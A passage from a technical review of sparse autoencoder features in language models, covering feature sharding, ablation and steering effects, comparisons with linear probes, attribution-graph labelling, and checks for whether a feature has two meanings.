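Makelov and colleagues allowed only two SAE features to change in each edit, then checked whether the model predicted the same next token as it did with the real activations from the altered sentence. SAEs with a plain ReLU did much worse than the labelled dictionary. Gated and TopK SAEs came close to it, especially when the researchers chose the features that worked best for each edit. Choosing features by how well they matched a label was less effective, so the features that best identify a name aren't always the best ones for changing it. These SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself, and plain SAEs trained on web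 text did worse.

An edit can succeed even if the feature it changes represents more than one concept. Makelov and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of the two names and their order. Swapping one feature for another would then always give the right answer, although each feature would mix three facts about the sentence. To guard against this, they also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. Their results depend on knowing the relevant labels in advance, which is realistic for a simple task like this but not for most text.

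### One meaning divided between features

Testing a feature's effects as well as its causes can also reveal the opposite of polysemanticity, where several features share one meaning. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The features have similar decoder vectors but different encoder vectors, so they add much the same thing to the stream in response to different words. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colours in descriptions of clothes and another for colours in descriptions of food, and each would look narrower than the concept the model represents.

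Their main example is a pair of features from an SAE with 65,536 features for layer 8 of Pythia-160m. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". All of these are determiners or function as determiners, since they introduce a noun. In 192 passages from Wikipedia, the features fired 316 and 57 times, but they fired on the same token only 7 times, or at about 2% of the 366 positions where either fired. The cosine was 0.21 between their encoder vectors and 0.74 between their decoder vectors.

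To compare the features' effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "Her stated" and "The strategy's main", and kept the 18 in which neither feature was active at the last token. They scaled the decoder vectors to the same length, added each one separately to the residual stream at that token, and measured the score of "aim" as the next word. The "the" feature raised the score by 0.56 on average and increased it in 15 of the 18 phrases. The possessive feature raised it by 0.61 on average and increased it in 16. On average, the two features raised the score by 0.47 more than two control features that fired about as often but had very different decoder vectors.

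This result supports the idea that the features share a function, perhaps preparing the model for a noun, but the test is limited. Zhang and Wang chose "aim" after an exploratory search and did not compare the effects on the whole vocabulary. The vectors also have a cosine of 0.74, so some similarity in their effects is unsurprising. Adding the vectors to the stream tests their effects, not whether the conditions that activate the features have anything in common.

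It's also unclear how common sharding is. Among pairs of features with decoder cosines of at least 0.7, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. But so did 80% of pairs with unrelated decoder vectors, so separate firing alone is not evidence of sharding. Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol read examples from the pairs that had similar decoder vectors and fired separately, in two rounds of judging. In both rounds, it identified the features as two kinds of one thing in 15.8% of these pairs, compared with 3.3% of a smaller set of control pairs. More than half of the pairs in each group had too few clear examples to judge.

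One of the clearer pairs, also from Pythia-160m, had one feature for "they" and another for "he" and "she". In a new set of texts, the two features never fired on the same token. Because singular and plural are really different, these could reasonably be described as two related concepts rather than one concept that the SAE has split. In absorption, by contrast, a general feature fails to fire on a particular case that a more specific feature covers.

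Sharding makes it harder to interpret a feature that fires on only one of two words. If "judge" activates one feature and "orange" activates another, the model may still use the same direction at both words. Overlapping directions can also connect unrelated concepts. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that features with unrelated meanings can interfere causally, and that this pattern recurs across models.

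### The same effect at two words

When one feature fires on both words, the natural test is to remove it at each word and compare how the model's predictions change. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, give reasons to doubt that different changes show the feature has two meanings. They removed features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each. For each context, they compared the model's next-token scores with and without the feature, using the SAE's reconstruction both times so that reconstruction errors wouldn't affect the comparison.

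The list of score changes is a vector. If a feature always has the same kind of effect, these vectors should point in nearly the same direction in every context, but this was rare. Hoang and colleagues selected features that help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough usable contexts, only 25 had a consistent direction. They also selected 239 features from tasks such as copying a word, applying a rule from the prompt and translating, and 3 of these had a consistent direction.

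Removing 20 of the features from these tasks together still reduced accuracy on a rule-following task from 100% to 17.9%, while removing similar sets of other features left it at 92.1% on average. A feature can help with one operation and still affect different words. For example, removing a feature that helps the model copy a word lowers the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Hoang and colleagues add that several distinct groups of effects don't prove that a feature is polysemantic, because the groups may reflect the wording of the prompts or the position of the token. Their evidence comes from one layer of one small model.

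Matching effects are also weaker evidence than they seem, especially near the end of the model. Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder vector. After the last layer, if we ignore the final normalisation, the change in a token's score is

−*f*ᵢ(*x*) (*u* · *d*ᵢ)

where *u* is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Only the activation *f*ᵢ(*x*) depends on the word where the feature fired. In the first invented example, the activations were 3 at "judge" and 4 at "orange", and the decoder vector was (0.4, 0.8, −0.4). For a possible next token with *u* = (1, 1, 0), the dot product is 1.2, so removing the feature lowers the score by 3.6 at "judge" and by 4.8 at "orange". For every other token, the two changes also have a ratio of 3 to 4. This would be true even if the feature responded to courts and fruit for completely unrelated reasons.

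Similar effects from removing the feature at each word are more informative at an earlier layer, because the later layers could have used the same vector differently in the two contexts. If the effects are also large, and removing other features of similar strength doesn't produce them, the model probably uses the feature in the same way at both words. That doesn't show that the same property of the text activated it. For example, the Llama neuron that adds "John" does so in answers about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. Whether it has one meaning or two depends on whether we name it for what activates it or for what it adds to the answer.

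## Practical use: what goes wrong when a feature has several triggers

People who use a feature usually rely on its label, so a trigger that the label omits can cause errors even if the feature has a single deeper meaning. For example, if a feature labelled "courts" also fires on fruit, someone who uses it to sort documents will misfile recipes as legal texts.

### From tokens to a verdict

A feature has an activation at every token, but a classifier has to produce one output for the whole text. Pooling reduces the activations to one value, usually the maximum over all tokens, the mean, or the value at the last token. The table shows the results for three invented 500-token texts, each ending in a full stop that doesn't activate the feature.

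| Text | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court report, activation 5 on 20 legal words | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Letter, activation 5 on a single "judge" | 5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Recipe, activation 5 on a single "orange" | 5 | 0.01 | 0 |

The maximum does not distinguish the three texts. The mean separates the court report from the recipe but not the letter from the recipe, so it works badly for a concept that matters even if the text mentions it only once, such as a threat. The last token is useful only if attention has moved the relevant information there.

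A second trigger causes the most false positives when texts are scored by the feature's maximum activation, because a single firing anywhere is enough to flag a text. Suppose the trigger fires on 0.1% of tokens, independently at each one. The probability that it never fires in a text of 500 tokens is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the maximum flags about 39% of texts unrelated to the label. That share is 5% for texts of 50 tokens and 99% for texts of 5,000. If 10 out of 1,000 texts of 500 tokens concern courts and the feature flags all 10, it also flags about 390 of the other 990, so only about one flag in 40 is correct.

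Words cluster in real text, which lowers these figures. If the firings come in groups of five, a 500-token text contains 0.1 groups on average, and the share falls to about 10%. A threshold also helps when the second trigger is weaker. In the invented corpus of 1,000 firings, no fruit word had an activation above 8, so a threshold of 8 would remove every false alarm from fruit, but it would also discard 234 of the 254 firings on legal words.

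### SAE features against linear probes

A linear probe can learn not to respond to a second trigger, because its training labels mark which responses are wrong. For example, if the negative examples for a court probe include recipes, training reduces the weight on whatever makes text about fruit score as text about courts. An SAE has no such labels, because it learns its features before anyone chooses the task.

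Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers that use SAE features with classifiers that use the residual stream directly. They tested both on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token. They chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a weighted sum of them. They also applied five other methods to the stream vector itself, including a plain linear probe, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

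Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, then compared the AUC of the two picks on new data. Trying many SAE probes and reporting only the best would have favoured SAEs by luck. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes had no advantage over a linear probe in a direct comparison.

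The choice of pooling explains part of an earlier, more favourable result. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE features on one dataset, using each feature's maximum over the text. Their baseline used the maximum of each stream coordinate, which is a weak choice because single coordinates need not mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooled SAE features on 60 of their tasks. Against baselines that saw only the last token, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a better kind of pooling:

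score = Σₜ *α*ₜ (*v* · *x*ₜ), where *α*ₜ = exp(*q* · *x*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*q* · *x*ₛ)

Here *x*ₜ is the residual stream vector at token *t*. Training sets *q*, which determines how much each token counts, and *v*, which determines what the probe reads at each token. When both sides could use either the pooled or the last-token version, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

Some labels in the same experiments were misleading. One feature separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues consider the description wrong. But the feature might respond to both Italian places and researchers' names, since the AUC was measured only on the places in the dataset. Another feature distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the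 AI texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often.

A feature's label can also be too broad. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase for "living room". SAE features had one notable success, on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with many wrong labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text did better than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels.

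The comparison measures how useful SAEs are overall, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from features with several triggers. In a weighted sum of 128 features, one feature can cancel another's unwanted response. Some of the shortfall may instead come from information the SAE fails to capture.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) later reproduced the gap between linear probes and SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. Because the concepts are known, noisy labels can't be the only cause of the gap. Some gap is unsurprising, though, since the probes learn from labels and the SAE does not.

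Gallifant and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2025 that SAE features beat ordinary probes on safety-related tasks. Their baseline used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues that such results need not contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies used different pooling, features, classifiers and baselines. The best pooling may also depend on the task. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that mean pooling worked slightly better than max pooling on 35 tasks such as identifying the language or topic of a text, where the evidence is usually spread over many tokens.

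### One label at every word

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model arrived at a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with an attribution graph, in which most nodes are features at particular tokens. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer onwards. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the value

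*A* = *a*ₛ *w*

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source. The weight *w* depends on how well the source's decoder vectors match the target's encoder vector, and on how much attention carries from one token to the other. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold.

A feature that fires at two words produces two nodes, but it usually has only one label, written from examples in other texts. Suppose the invented feature is in such a graph with the label "courts". The text is now "The judge peeled an orange and drank the", and the model predicts "juice".

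| Node | Activation | Weight to a "say juice" feature | Edge | Usual label | Correct label here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "judge" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | courts | courts |
| "orange" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | courts | fruit |

Both nodes write the same decoder vector, so the weights differ only because attention to "orange" is stronger. The weights are correct, but the feature's usual label makes the main path appear to run from courts to juice. Suppressing the feature at "orange" would lower the score of "juice". A researcher could mistake this for confirmation of that path, but the experiment would confirm only the edge and would not test the label.

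Ameisen and colleagues handle features with several triggers by grouping nodes by hand into "supernodes" according to what matters for the prompt. When a model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers group them together because only the initial D matters. For a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the Michael Jordan group includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy". This is reasonable because a graph for one prompt needs only the meaning that applies there. But the researcher has to choose that meaning, and may choose the one that fits the path they expect.

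It is easy to mislabel a feature even when the right answer is clear. Ameisen and colleagues labelled some arithmetic features from ordinary text examples, then plotted their responses to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that one feature they had labelled as sums ending in 5 actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for features that respond to sentences about courts or fruit can't be checked this way, because no plot can cover every such sentence.

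Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, relabel features by testing them on a few related prompts. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature fired on "is", with an activation of 3.6. In another prompt, it reached 62.9 on "the" just before "capital". Several other uses of "is" did not activate it. They renamed the feature "say capital". It also fired on "is" before "Austin" and on "the" before "seat of government", so it may prepare for any mention of a capital, not just the word "capital".

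To test their labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for the most influential features in the graph. For questions about painters, it worked only 18.9% of the time. A pair counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked, but the same rule applied to the random features. The test supports each group as a whole, but a group can succeed even if some of its nodes are mislabeled.

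*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes what a unit does in the prompts under study. For a neuron at one token, it estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. These estimates should distinguish "judge" from "orange" in the invented graph if the neuron's causes or effects differ between the two words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so the words around a highlighted token are often not enough to label the neuron.

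*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources. A language model groups features using descriptions written from five examples and the tokens each feature promotes. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 cases for questions like the one about Dallas. However, it ignores the position of each node, so it would start with the same description for a feature at "judge" and at "orange". Its labels were also too coarse for arithmetic. Because dominant features scored slightly worse on DAME, Zhang and Wang recommend checking them before using an SAE for tracing or intervention.

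### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream to change what the model writes. Researchers often add it at every token, including those where the feature would normally be inactive. In the first invented example, the decoder vector was (0.4, 0.8, −0.4). Suppose later layers measure content about courts along the direction of the vector at "judge", and content about fruit along the direction of the vector at "orange". Adding five times the decoder vector then raises the courts reading by 2.4 and the fruit reading by 4.0 at every position. Changing the steering strength scales both increases by the same factor, so it can't remove one and keep the other.

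A feature with several triggers doesn't always cause this problem. Steering uses only the decoder vector, so a feature with two triggers and one effect, like the neuron that adds "John", may still produce a single change. Choosing units that separate meanings doesn't guarantee that an edit will affect only the intended meaning, since Ait Hou and Hwa's restricted edits still affected the other one.

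Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how steering with Auto Steer affects model performance. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, selects SAE features from a written request. They had two Llama models answer 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, in 14 styles such as "funny" or "concise", and compared Auto Steer against requesting the style in the prompt.

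| Model and method | Correct answers | Coherence (out of 5) | Match to requested style (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompt | 66.2% | 4.62 | 2.98 |
| Llama 8B, steering | 46.3% | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 86.9% | 4.94 | 3.11 |
| Llama 70B, steering | 73.4% | 3.89 | 3.57 |

Sprejer and colleagues found that steering produced more of the requested style but many more wrong answers. They counted a response without a properly marked answer as wrong, so some of the drop in accuracy reflects incoherent output rather than missing knowledge. The tool also changes several features at once, and they did not compare it with random directions. The drop may therefore come from the size of the change, the combination of features, or unwanted meanings of individual features.

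*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) comes closer to isolating the last of these by steering one feature at a time, at the last token only. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured how similar the changes in next-token scores were across contexts and how many features in a later SAE changed. On a similarity scale where 1 means the changes always lie along the same line, the average in tests on new text was above 0.8 in Pythia-70m but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is uneven because Duan steered Pythia after the fifth of its six layers, where adding the same vector has much the same effect in any context. In GPT-2, features with decoder vectors close to those of other features tended to change more features in the later SAE, with a rank correlation of 0.47. That fits the interference account, but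 the best predictor differed between models.

The number of token positions steered also matters. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that an existing steering method, at its best settings, collapsed on MMLU when applied at every token, producing fragments of web addresses. Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering usually activates a feature throughout a sequence, and that strong steering with token-level features often makes the model repeat words. Their persistent features are better suited to steering whole sequences because training rewards them for staying active.

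A single feature can have different effects at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma-2-2B feature whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. When they subtracted its direction at every token, scaled to about a quarter of the residual stream vector's typical length, the model replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" voice and remained coherent. They conclude that the feature's label describes only one range of the direction's effects. Later layers may be reacting to a vector that ordinary text might never produce, so the new voice need not be a second meaning of the feature.

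### Testing one feature

If an SAE feature activates on both "judge" and "orange" in the same sentence, the following checks can help tell whether it has two meanings or a single meaning that the reader has missed.

1. Sample activations from every range, using several kinds of text. If legal words and fruit words both appear among the strong activations, the label has to cover both. If fruit appears only among the weakest, interference is more likely.

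2. Vary the context and the word separately. Responses to "lawyer" and "lemon" but not "cage" support two meanings, while a response to "cage" points to a shared spelling or part of speech. If the feature no longer fires on "judge" and "orange" in unrelated sentences, it depends on context.

3. Delete or replace earlier words in the original sentence, singly and in pairs. If changing "judge" also silences the feature at "orange", the first word probably caused both responses. If only the response at "judge" changes, the immediate causes are separate, although the two words may still share a concept.

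4. Remove the feature at each word separately, at a layer well before the last, and compare the changes in the model's predictions. Large, similar changes suggest a shared function, and a name based on that function may fit best. Different changes are only weak evidence for two meanings.

5. Run the same texts through a larger dictionary for the same layer. If separate features now cover courts and fruit, and their decoder vectors and effects differ, the smaller dictionary probably merged two concepts. If one feature still covers both, a small dictionary is a less likely cause, and a shared concept or a direction that the model itself uses for both becomes more likely. A split alone proves little. Ameisen and colleagues found no single feature active in all of twelve prompts that their model completed with "during", and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. If the new features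 have similar decoder vectors and effects, they may be parts of one concept. A gap in either feature's responses may also be due to absorption.
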